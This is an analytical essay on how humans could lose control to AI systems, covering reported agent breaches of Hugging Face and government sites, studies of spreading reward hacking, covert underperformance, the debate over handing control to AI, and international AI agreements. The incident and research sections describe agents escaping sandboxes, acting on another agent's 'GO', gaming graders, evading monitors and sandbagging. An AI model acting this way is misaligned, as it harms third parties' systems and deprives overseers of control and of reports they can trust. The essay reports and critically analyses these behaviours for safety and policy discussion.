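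AI could be harder to give up than reactors were. When Japan shut down its reactors, it lost part of its electricity supply, but its ministries could still plan for the shortage. A country that had left planning, administration and policing to AI would be giving up the systems it needed to manage the change. It might still succeed if it went slowly. The state that lived on AI profits could replace a twentieth of its AI revenue each year while it retrained people, though several governments in a row would have to keep to the plan.

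Kulveit and colleagues call the loss they describe "effectively irreversible". They argue convincingly that reversal would become harder, but for most areas of life they don't show that it would become impossible. The exceptions are skills that nobody is left to teach and, above all, the use of force. A government with human police can lose control of them if it goes too far. If machines did the policing and obeyed only the government, or nobody, people might be willing to sacrifice anything to take control back and still have no way to do it.

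## AI systems that act outside the authority they were given

People could come to depend on AI even if every system did only what they allowed. Delegating to AI becomes riskier if some systems exceed the authority they were given.

A bank might let an AI system approve loans of up to $50,000 and have an officer check a sample every week. These safeguards work only if the system keeps to what the bank has authorized it to do. If it splits a $200,000 loan into four smaller ones to get around the limit, the officer might catch this the following week and switch the system off. But if it can also edit the records she checks, or open accounts for itself that keep working after she closes the first one, she may be unable to stop it. This would be a small takeover, because the bank would have lost control without handing it over.

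### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, OpenAI had given the agents a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, on isolated virtual computers without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that got stuck tried to cheat. They left notes for each other in a service meant only for installing software, got onto the internet, and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers. OpenAI's technical report found that they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

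| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have broken into the software service, and starts closing the routes it knows about |
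| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

Sixty-eight days passed between the first note and OpenAI's decision to stop the tests. People at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem several times, but the managers who dealt with the July outage didn't realize what the notes meant. Hugging Face, the victim, reacted faster. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before the alert that made OpenAI stop the tests.

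Even the final response was slow compared with the agents. The 19 July alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials, like the loan system that edits its own records, might be able to interfere with the people supervising it. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers, although they did try to fool the programs that graded them.

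Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. The 198 tasks (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. Many agents already had the right answer but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader didn't check this, so their further hacking didn't raise their scores.

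Some agents recognized that they were exceeding their authority. One paused because it reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, treating the message as authorization even though the other agent wasn't entitled to give it. Other agents read the notes, called the hacking unethical and refused to take part.

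Besides pausing some training, OpenAI restricted access to the model mainly responsible and isolated its test computers more strictly. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training its models to ask for help or stop when a task is impossible. It reports that in a new test based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without the safeguards customers get, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

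### Government websites

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used several US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents read public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and used Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had entered accounts or changed anything.

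Outside researchers found more aggressive behavior. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), working with the AI research lab Transluce, report in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education site on 17 June. One was a crude hacking attempt, which failed. The agents seem to have been answering a test question about which of four states had the most school counselors per victim of race-related bullying. The researchers told the department on 25 September, and it found no effect on its systems. They have found no case in which agents obtained non-public information from the government sites, and they don't attribute all the activity to OpenAI.

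OpenAI was slow to disclose some incidents it already knew about. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, reports that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. OpenAI also stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Better monitoring of agents wouldn't have shortened these delays in disclosure.

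### Cheating that spreads

The agents in the Hugging Face incident influenced each other, which tests of single agents would miss. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this kind of influence in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, but its instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

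In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that other agents learn from an accepted cheat both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. They would still learn the method from a rejected cheat, so a company might do better to hide rejected work from them.

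Warnings reduced cheating more when they came early. Without a warning, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning, and to 2 with two warnings. Once the cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Replacing the agents also seemed to reduce cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, while 32% of those that had started with an empty record cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

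Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work. The results also differed by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Google DeepMind saw cheating spread in a simulated mathematics conference, where 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. According to *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), the agents correctly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes, then one discovered a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. Some agents were reluctant at first but joined in under competitive pressure.

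According to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor* (2026), other agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organizers a technical report with a proposed fix. The organizers read the complaints only after the contest had collapsed. Nobody was harmed because the experiment was isolated, but a company that handles complaints the same way could also read them too late. People don't have to read everything to avoid this problem. The agents were claiming solutions about twice as fast as before, so an automatic alarm triggered by that increase might have stopped the contest until someone could look.

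### Covert underperformance

An AI system can also take a decision away from people by secretly doing less than they asked. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to train a model to evade monitoring, so that the company can build better monitors. If the agent's own training has led it to treat such work as wrong, it might discard a working solution and report that the problem is too hard.

An employee who openly refuses a task leaves her manager free to change it or give it to someone else. If she pretends the task is too hard, she has made the decision for him. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has gained real authority by keeping him uninformed.

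The test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident measures whether a model goes beyond its authorized target, so it wouldn't catch an agent that holds back effort. A company that relied on such an agent for safety research might conclude that its safety problems were harder than they were. It could then fall behind on safety while its capabilities work continued as normal.

### Are these ordinary engineering failures?

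There is a good case that incidents like the Hugging Face breach are unusual. OpenAI calls it an "outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents coincided. OpenAI had also switched off or left out many of the safeguards it gives customers. When it later tested a model with its usual product instructions and software, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

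Critics of OpenAI also point to familiar mistakes. In a letter to its chief executive, the US congressman Casar (2026) blamed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices". Görgen cites a *New York Times* report that employees had warned managers months earlier about inadequate monitoring during tests, and had been told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

The agents' aims were ordinary too. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the intrusion said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* reports that Reuters found OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorized messages, but that this didn't amount to hacking and was in some respects closer to spam.

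The main reply is that the agents worked around OpenAI's fixes, which an ordinary fault doesn't do. OpenAI closed their known routes on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July they had found new ones. According to Görgen, OpenAI also admitted another intrusion on 20 September, weeks after announcing new safeguards.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that when one copy of a model goes wrong in a given situation, other copies are likely to do the same. Suppose ten inspectors each miss 10% of faults. All ten will miss the same fault once in ten billion cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in ten cases if they are copies that make identical mistakes. The foundation therefore recommends monitoring a model with a different one, ideally from another family.

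Fixes may also stop working as models improve. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra-class models could evade its monitoring of their reasoning, although the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the models to try.

The engineering view seems right about the causes, but it understates how hard prevention is. Companies have to apply the known fixes before the next model finds a way around them, and the companies are in a hurry. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure.

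None of these cases was a lasting loss of control. The Hugging Face incident probably meets the EU code's definition, because OpenAI couldn't reliably direct its agents, but it falls well short of the International AI Safety Report's. OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day it understood what was happening, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. The shutdown caused expensive delays to its research, but hardly anyone outside the company depended on those agents. A hospital that had left its prescriptions and staffing to similar agents would find it much harder to switch them all off within a day.

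## Whether handing over control would be a good thing

People who defend a handover imagine an AI that is much more capable than any human government and really wants what is good for people. They ask why people should still insist on running things themselves if such a system existed and they had good reason to trust it. They are not defending a handover to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hardly anyone would want to be governed by.

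### The case for a handover

The essayist Scott Alexander made the best-known case for handing over control in *Against Against Handover*, in October 2026. He treats government as a service that people may automate. Residents of a town don't usually care whether a person or a machine treats their water, as long as it is clean. If laws and courts are also just means to an end, people might reasonably leave them to machines too.

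Alexander describes five versions of a handover, ranging from a limited guardianship to a system he calls "God". A guardian might only prevent wars and engineered plagues, and leave everything else to parliaments and town councils. "God" would arrange the whole world as it saw fit. Teslo thinks Alexander favors this last version, and quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's.

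If an AI were fully aligned, any restriction on it would be either useless or harmful. Suppose people tell such an AI to spend half its effort on curing cancer. If that is a wise use of its effort, the AI would have done it anyway, and if it isn't, the instruction makes things worse. But this follows only because the word "fully" rules out every case in which a restriction would help. The argument also depends on the AI being fully aligned, so it is not a reason to hand control to the systems of 2026.

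Other people accept a handover because they fear something worse. The AI company employee who told Teslo he saw no option but rule by AI added that it was still much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Suppose he thinks rule by AI has a 70% chance of turning out well, and trying to keep human control of a superintelligence has a 40% chance. He should then prefer the handover. Someone who also gives rule by AI a 70% chance, but gives trying to keep human control a 90% chance, should reject it. So people can disagree about a handover even if they agree about how well AI would govern.

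Neither Alexander nor this employee wants humanity to disappear. Teslo distinguishes their view from successionism, the belief that it would be acceptable for humans to die out if something better replaced them. Ginevra Lily Davis, for example, suggests in her essay *The Silicon Man* that creating successors might fulfil humanity's purpose. Arguments against human extinction are objections to her view, but not to a handover.

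Teslo finds it hard to get a concrete account of what a handover would look like, and considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by some of the most prominent people in AI safety, the most concrete one. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketches a fairly modest version in which people hand over control because they fear that their AI systems would otherwise run out of time to deal with an outside threat, such as a rogue superintelligence or a rival lab that might soon create one. The systems stick to limited goals and cautious methods, since they may not be aligned in every situation. They might slow AI progress, partly by negotiating better than people can. They also interview people about their values, and leave larger projects such as expanding into space until later.

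The post assumes that people hand off both decisions and trust, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo treats as separate. People hand off decisions when they let AI systems decide on their own, and they hand off trust when they count on AI systems that could betray them not to do so. A shop that lets software set its prices has handed off decisions, but it can still switch the software off. A government could make every decision itself and still be vulnerable to betrayal by the AI systems that wrote its security software. Handing off trust is more dangerous, because people who have handed off only decisions can still correct mistakes.

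### Whether anyone could tell that an AI is benevolent

Teslo doubts that people could ever determine that an AI is benevolent. Alexander requires only that they satisfy themselves that it is, and they could be wrong.

The problem Christiano raised applies to tests, because a system that wanted influence would do its best to pass them. Suppose half the systems a company might build would govern well, and that these always pass its tests. If the bad systems passed 90% of the time because they could tell what the testers wanted, a pass would raise the company's confidence that a system would govern well from 50% to only about 53%. If the tests caught 99% of the bad systems, a pass would raise it to about 99%. Running more tests wouldn't help much if a bad system could tell what the testers wanted in all of them.

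Present tests don't seem good enough for this purpose. OpenAI's agents cheated on many of their tests, and its Astra-class models can evade monitoring of their reasoning, at least when told to try. No test can fully imitate ruling a country. Even if an AI system had a good record in lesser jobs, somebody could always have switched it off while it was doing them.

Defenders of a handover could reply that voters choose presidents on much thinner evidence. A company could run an AI system through 10,000 simulated crises before giving it power, which nobody can do with a presidential candidate. That advantage might make an AI system a better choice than a human for a four-year term. But a permanent ruler would need to pass a much stricter test. Voters can manage with thin evidence because they get another chance in a few years, and because a president shares power with a legislature and courts.

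It would help if people could read a system's aims directly. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might trust each other more easily because they could inspect each other's source code. A commenter objected that developers grow modern AI systems rather than construct them, and that these systems can't interpret their own weights (the numbers that determine their behavior) any better than people can interpret their own neurons. If researchers solved this problem, the case against a handover would be much weaker. The difficulty of verification is therefore a very good reason not to hand over control soon, but it may not be a reason never to do it.

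Even a benevolent system would have to decide whose values to follow. According to the same post, the system must learn which judgments people make, work out the values behind them, and then find some consensus among people whose values differ. The post predicts that this last step will be "a complete mess". If half of a country wanted to allow assisted dying and half wanted to forbid it, testing whether the AI had good intentions wouldn't show which half it should side with.

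### Who has agreed to it

Teslo also asks what role the consent of most of humanity plays. Lovely (2026) objects more broadly in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people, and that nobody would if they had the chance.

Alexander's phrase "to our own satisfaction" leaves open whether a company's safety team, one government or the voters of every country would have to be satisfied. A company that let AI make its internal decisions would at first bind only itself. But if the AI then became too powerful for anyone else to refuse, the company would have made the choice for everybody.

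One reply is that people rarely consent to the governments they live under. No living American voted to adopt the US Constitution. But Americans who dislike it can try to move to another country, and people under a world government run by AI would have nowhere to go. Even a vote wouldn't solve this problem, because a 60% majority would permanently bind the other 40%. That might be acceptable for a guardian that only prevented nuclear war, since the minority could live much as before, but it is much harder to accept for "God".

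Control can also shift before anyone asks the voters. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a choice legislators face when they start using AI. If their offices use it mainly to write down what party leaders or powerful interest groups want, legislators give up their own power to those leaders and groups. If they use it to hear from more constituents and argue for their own positions, they can become stronger. In both cases, voters might see the same parliament passing the same number of laws. This is a problem for the idea of government as a service, because automating the service can change who controls it.

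Williams writes that a handover is extremely unpopular with the general public. He is probably right, but the polls cited in this dispute are about other things. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data center in their community and 77% worried that such centers would raise electricity costs. Someone could oppose a local data center but accept being governed by AI, or the reverse. Castro also mentions a November USC Annenberg survey that found broad support for more oversight, but people can want more oversight of AI companies without having an opinion about a handover.

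The results of a poll about a handover would depend heavily on its wording. Probably few people would say yes to "Should humanity give AI permanent control of its future?" Many more might agree that "AI should decide benefit claims if it makes fewer mistakes than officials and people can appeal to a human." The second wording describes delegation, though, so widespread agreement with it wouldn't show support for a handover. To test Alexander's view, a pollster would have to ask people to assume that the AI was fully aligned. Many would reasonably refuse to assume that, and their answers would show what they thought of AI companies rather than AI government.

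### Whether self-rule matters for its own sake

Some opponents of a handover think a society would lose something important by letting AI make its decisions, even if its people ended up happier. Many people would say the same of a woman who let her parents choose her job, her home and her husband, even if they chose better than she could.

Castro reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares government by AI to autocracy. He argues that even if a central authority could make decisions more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Dean Ball, who now heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, takes a similar view in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). He writes that no amount of scientific discovery or economic growth is worth the long-run loss of individual autonomy, and that people could be losing their power even while they continued to vote.

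A benevolent AI might let people govern themselves, but it could withdraw that permission at any time.

The first of two good replies to this objection is that most people have very little collective power to lose. One vote almost never decides a national election, and people in dictatorships don't have even that. The control people usually experience is over their own lives, and a limited guardian could leave that alone. A farmer in North Korea might become much freer under such a guardian. Someone in Denmark would have much more to lose, especially if the ruler were "God".

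The other reply is that self-rule can't outweigh everything else. In the post that Castro quotes, Amodei ruled out ever giving up legitimacy or self-determination to gain efficiency or security. Taken literally, this would forbid a handover even if it were the only way to prevent human extinction, which would end self-rule too. Self-rule is therefore a strong objection to a handover that would make people richer, but a weak one if people need the handover to survive. So it matters a lot whether the employee Teslo quotes was right that nobody can stop superintelligence.

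In a lecture at Harvard in October, which he published the next month as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), Ball attacked the assumption that AI will take more and more control of companies and governments, which he thinks too many people in the industry have accepted. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people hold this view because they feel the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If so, they have not considered whether it should happen.

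His evidence against inevitability is that events have moved more slowly than believers would have predicted. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have expected far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair criticism of their forecasting, but unemployment is a poor measure of who makes decisions, since the loan officers who approve everything still have jobs.

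Ball also said he could be wrong. He thought that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, many of the basic principles of liberalism might have to go. This seems to conflict with his claim that no amount of growth is worth the loss of autonomy. He may only be predicting that those principles would become impossible to maintain. But if he means that people should then give them up, he values self-rule partly for its results.

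### Mistakes that can't be undone

People have usually been able to replace human governments that made terrible mistakes. If a handover to AI were permanent, people would have to be right about the AI the first time.

This gives even a convinced supporter a reason to wait. Suppose she is 95% sure that a system is benevolent, and each further year of testing would halve her remaining doubt. Suppose also that each year of human rule carries a 1% risk of a catastrophe as bad as rule by a malevolent AI.

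| Year of waiting | Doubt at the start | Doubt at the end | Risk removed by testing | Risk added by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5 points | 1 point |
| Second | 2.5% | 1.25% | 1.25 points | 1 point |
| Third | 1.25% | 0.625% | 0.625 points | 1 point |

She should wait two years and then hand over control. If human rule carried a 5% risk each year, she should hand it over at once. If testing taught her nothing, waiting would also be pointless, though she might then question the basis for her 95% confidence. If she could easily reverse the handover, she could start earlier, because a mistake would do much less harm.

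*three thoughts on civilisational handoff* offers some hope that AI systems might later hand decisions back to people. One possible reason is that an enemy who stole a copy of a governing AI could simulate it to learn how it would react, which would be much harder to do with a human leader. The post therefore recommends keeping human institutions in place during a handover.

A commenter replied that keeping the institutions wouldn't be enough, because people who only reviewed the AI's proposals would lose the ability to make their own. If the AI governed well, no one would notice the loss, and paying people to practice would look like a waste of money.

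A more basic problem is that the chance of AI voluntarily returning control doesn't protect people much against the mistake they have most reason to fear, which is handing control to a malevolent or badly mistaken system. Such a system would be much less likely to return control than a benevolent one. A benevolent system might give control back, but people would have the least need to take it back from that system.

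### What people at Anthropic want

On 25 November, the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that executives at other AI companies objected to an idea it described as common inside Anthropic, that people ought to give up "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Critics told Axios that this could lead step by step to people giving up their free will.

This claim is easy to exaggerate because "some decision-making power" could mean anything from fixing a bug to running a country. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the framing uncharitable at best, because he already lets Anthropic's model Claude make some decisions when he codes with it. In Castro's summary of the report, some people at Anthropic believe AI could eventually take over decisions that people now make. This version covers fewer people and describes what could happen rather than what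 should.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he believed people should surrender their free will to AI. He said legitimate democratic processes should govern AI, and that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios told Castro it stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

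Amodei's distinction is useful, but it doesn't address how individual tasks can add up. Drafting a budget, assessing a benefit claim and writing a safety regulation are all tasks, and an AI system that completed enough of them would be doing most of the work of a government. Castro also reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari's biggest fear is that in five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. That could happen without anyone deciding that AI should govern. Amodei does recognize the problem in the case of AI systems that build their successors, where he thinks limits may be necessary.

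He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about "human control and agency" while building much the same products as Anthropic. Their stated positions are close to his. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at an event in November that a gradual handover of society's future to AI was a "terrible idea".

There is little documentary evidence against Amodei's denial. Lovely points to an old Anthropic slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide suggests that someone at Anthropic once found rule by AI attractive, but "in a box" might also mean that people could keep the AI contained. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything he knows Amodei to have said in public. The closest he found to a counterexample was a 2023 company slide, and he doubts that it had full corporate approval.

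Williams doesn't believe the denial. He says it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that Amodei supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. But Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher there, has also publicly disavowed the idea. Williams adds that supporting a handover is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has a lot of influence in AI safety, especially at Anthropic.

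He also cites Teslo's personal estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, and that support is even higher inside AI companies. Her figure may include both people who want a handover and people who, like the employee she quotes, merely prefer it to extinction. Even if the figure is accurate, it is very weak evidence of any one person's view. Someone picked at random from a group with 40% support would be more likely to oppose a handover than to support it, and Amodei has publicly opposed it.

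### Whether there is any alternative

Whether Amodei could act on his beliefs may matter more than the argument over what they are. Mowshowitz thinks most leaders of AI companies sincerely dislike the idea of a handover but have no better plan. As far as he can tell, every proposed way of building superintelligence without handing over control would either lead to something worse or soon fail. The only alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

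His argument doesn't assume that anyone wants a handover. The pressure that made both banks drop human approval could also make people give up some control over superintelligent systems. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon makes the same point. He wrote that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organizations have succeeded by giving more of themselves to machines, whatever their original goals.

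Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, comes close to accepting both parts of the dilemma. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), he thinks people shouldn't accept handing society over to AI, but he also finds it hard to imagine people controlling unrestrained recursive self-improvement. If he is right about both, somebody has to restrain that self-improvement for people to keep control.

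The most developed alternative that Mowshowitz discusses comes from Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked on AI safety at OpenAI. Barak wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use their lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Because the monitoring never stops, people would not have to decide that a system deserves permanent trust.

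The plan depends on how fast aligned and misaligned systems improve. Suppose the aligned systems are twice as capable by some measure, but improve 2.5-fold a year while the misaligned ones improve threefold because their developers skip safety work. The lead would disappear in less than four years. If a cap held both to the same rate, the lead would last, but the misaligned systems could still eventually become capable enough to be dangerous. Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the current path. According to Mowshowitz, Barak accepts that his plan needs a cap on the rate of progress and doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

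Ball would rely on a balance of power to stop any single actor or small group from dominating the rest, much as the founders of the United States set ambition against ambition. He also wants human institutions to keep their primacy. A balance of power is a good answer to the danger that one company or dictator controls everything, but a less complete answer to Mowshowitz, because several superintelligent systems could keep each other in check without leaving people any influence. The balance would also have to survive one company pulling far ahead, which recursive self-improvement might allow.

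Still, Mowshowitz has found all the existing proposals inadequate, which is weaker evidence than showing that an alternative is impossible, especially since people have only recently begun to make such proposals. A plan also doesn't have to work forever. If monitoring kept people in control for ten years, they could use that time to find something better.

Competition could also break up his own preferred option, which is not to build superintelligence. A ban works only if every company and government able to build superintelligence holds back, and each might gain a great deal by cheating. But people could detect many violations of a ban before a superintelligence existed, while they still had the power to respond. Under Barak's plan, they might discover the failure only when the systems they needed to stop were already more capable than the ones protecting them.

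## What world leaders have agreed, and whether agreement can come in time

A ban on superintelligence or a cap on the rate of AI progress would need governments to agree. World leaders talked about AI a great deal in the autumn of 2026 but agreed on very little that anyone could enforce.

The value of an agreement depends largely on what happens to a government that breaks it. Suppose two governments say they will never let AI launch a missile without an officer's approval. If this is only a declaration, either can change its mind next year and suffer only some embarrassment. If they put it in a treaty, breaking it is unlawful, but a government could still do so in secret. The rule is much stronger if inspectors can examine the launch systems and a violation would bring sanctions.

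By early December 2026, none of the main steps that leaders had taken on AI that autumn came with inspectors or sanctions.

| Step | What it asks for | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Summaries of research, and discussion | Advice only |
| Statement by 22 countries, 21 September | AI stays under human control | Declaration |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Talks, and warnings about serious incidents | Declaration |
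| White House commitment, 29 September | Controls and audits at AI companies | Declaration, with auditors the companies hire |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November | People take part in major military decisions | Declaration |
| Mandate on autonomous weapons, 21 November | A draft of international rules | Undecided |

Some binding rules on AI exist. The EU's AI Act is law in 27 countries and allows large fines, although the EU may delay much of its enforcement. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds the countries that ratify it, but it excludes national defense and gives each country some choice over how to deal with private companies.

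### A week at the United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who summarize research for governments without telling them what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a series of meetings where governments and others discuss the subject.

They could still be useful, because governments that disagree about the facts will struggle to agree on a law. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted a climate convention two years later. But the world emits far more carbon dioxide now than it did then, so agreement among experts doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

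On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, the AI panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" and pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes that week from the point of view of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Also on 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On 22 September, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

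Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted enforceable laws. The 22 countries are about a ninth of the UN's members, and neither Finland nor Norway has a leading frontier AI company. Their declaration shows that some governments take the danger seriously, but it gives them no new power over the companies responsible for it.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have negotiated longest over weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval. They have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. On 5 September 2026, almost 13 years after the talks began, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

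In November they met in Geneva to decide what to do next. More than 100 countries wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Those hopes failed on 21 November, after an all-night session couldn't overcome Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The conference instead asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. The United States had also been reluctant, as The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports.

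Both headlines about that night are partly right. Governments agreed for the first time to start drafting rules on these weapons, but they left open whether the rules would bind anyone. If the text becomes a treaty, countries will still have to ratify it.

Much of the delay comes from the consensus rule, which lets any of the convention's 128 parties block a decision. If each party were 99% likely to accept a text and decided independently, the text would pass only about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸). Governments influence each other, which can make agreement easier, but a single determined opponent can still block it.

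Countries can avoid this problem by negotiating elsewhere. When talks under the same convention produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty. They signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in December 1997, about 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty still did a lot of good because many of the countries that did join had used mines or suffered from them. A ban on autonomous weapons without the countries best able to build them would do much less.

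The convention has also worked well at least once. In 1995 its members banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely, so governments can sometimes agree on rules before a technology spreads. But armies could give up those lasers without losing much, and autonomous drones look far more useful to them.

### Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China could matter more than an agreement among all the other governments, because companies in these two countries train nearly all of the most capable models.

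Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in late September 2026. The American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They couldn't agree on what to call the technology, and the official accounts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) announce a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the American side and an "AI Dialogue" on the Chinese side. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American name doesn't mean the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense.

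A channel for reporting incidents is a modest but sensible start. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. But the message would help only if the right person received and believed it. A week before the leaders met again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to send prompt warnings, yet public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI took about a week to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, so a government might have nothing to report until long after the other side had noticed the damage.

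*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also hoped the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release. This could help people keep control, because a dangerous model can cause harm in either country, whoever built it. Exchanging methods is harder than setting up a telephone line, because a government that explains how it tests a model for hacking ability may have to reveal something about what the model can do.

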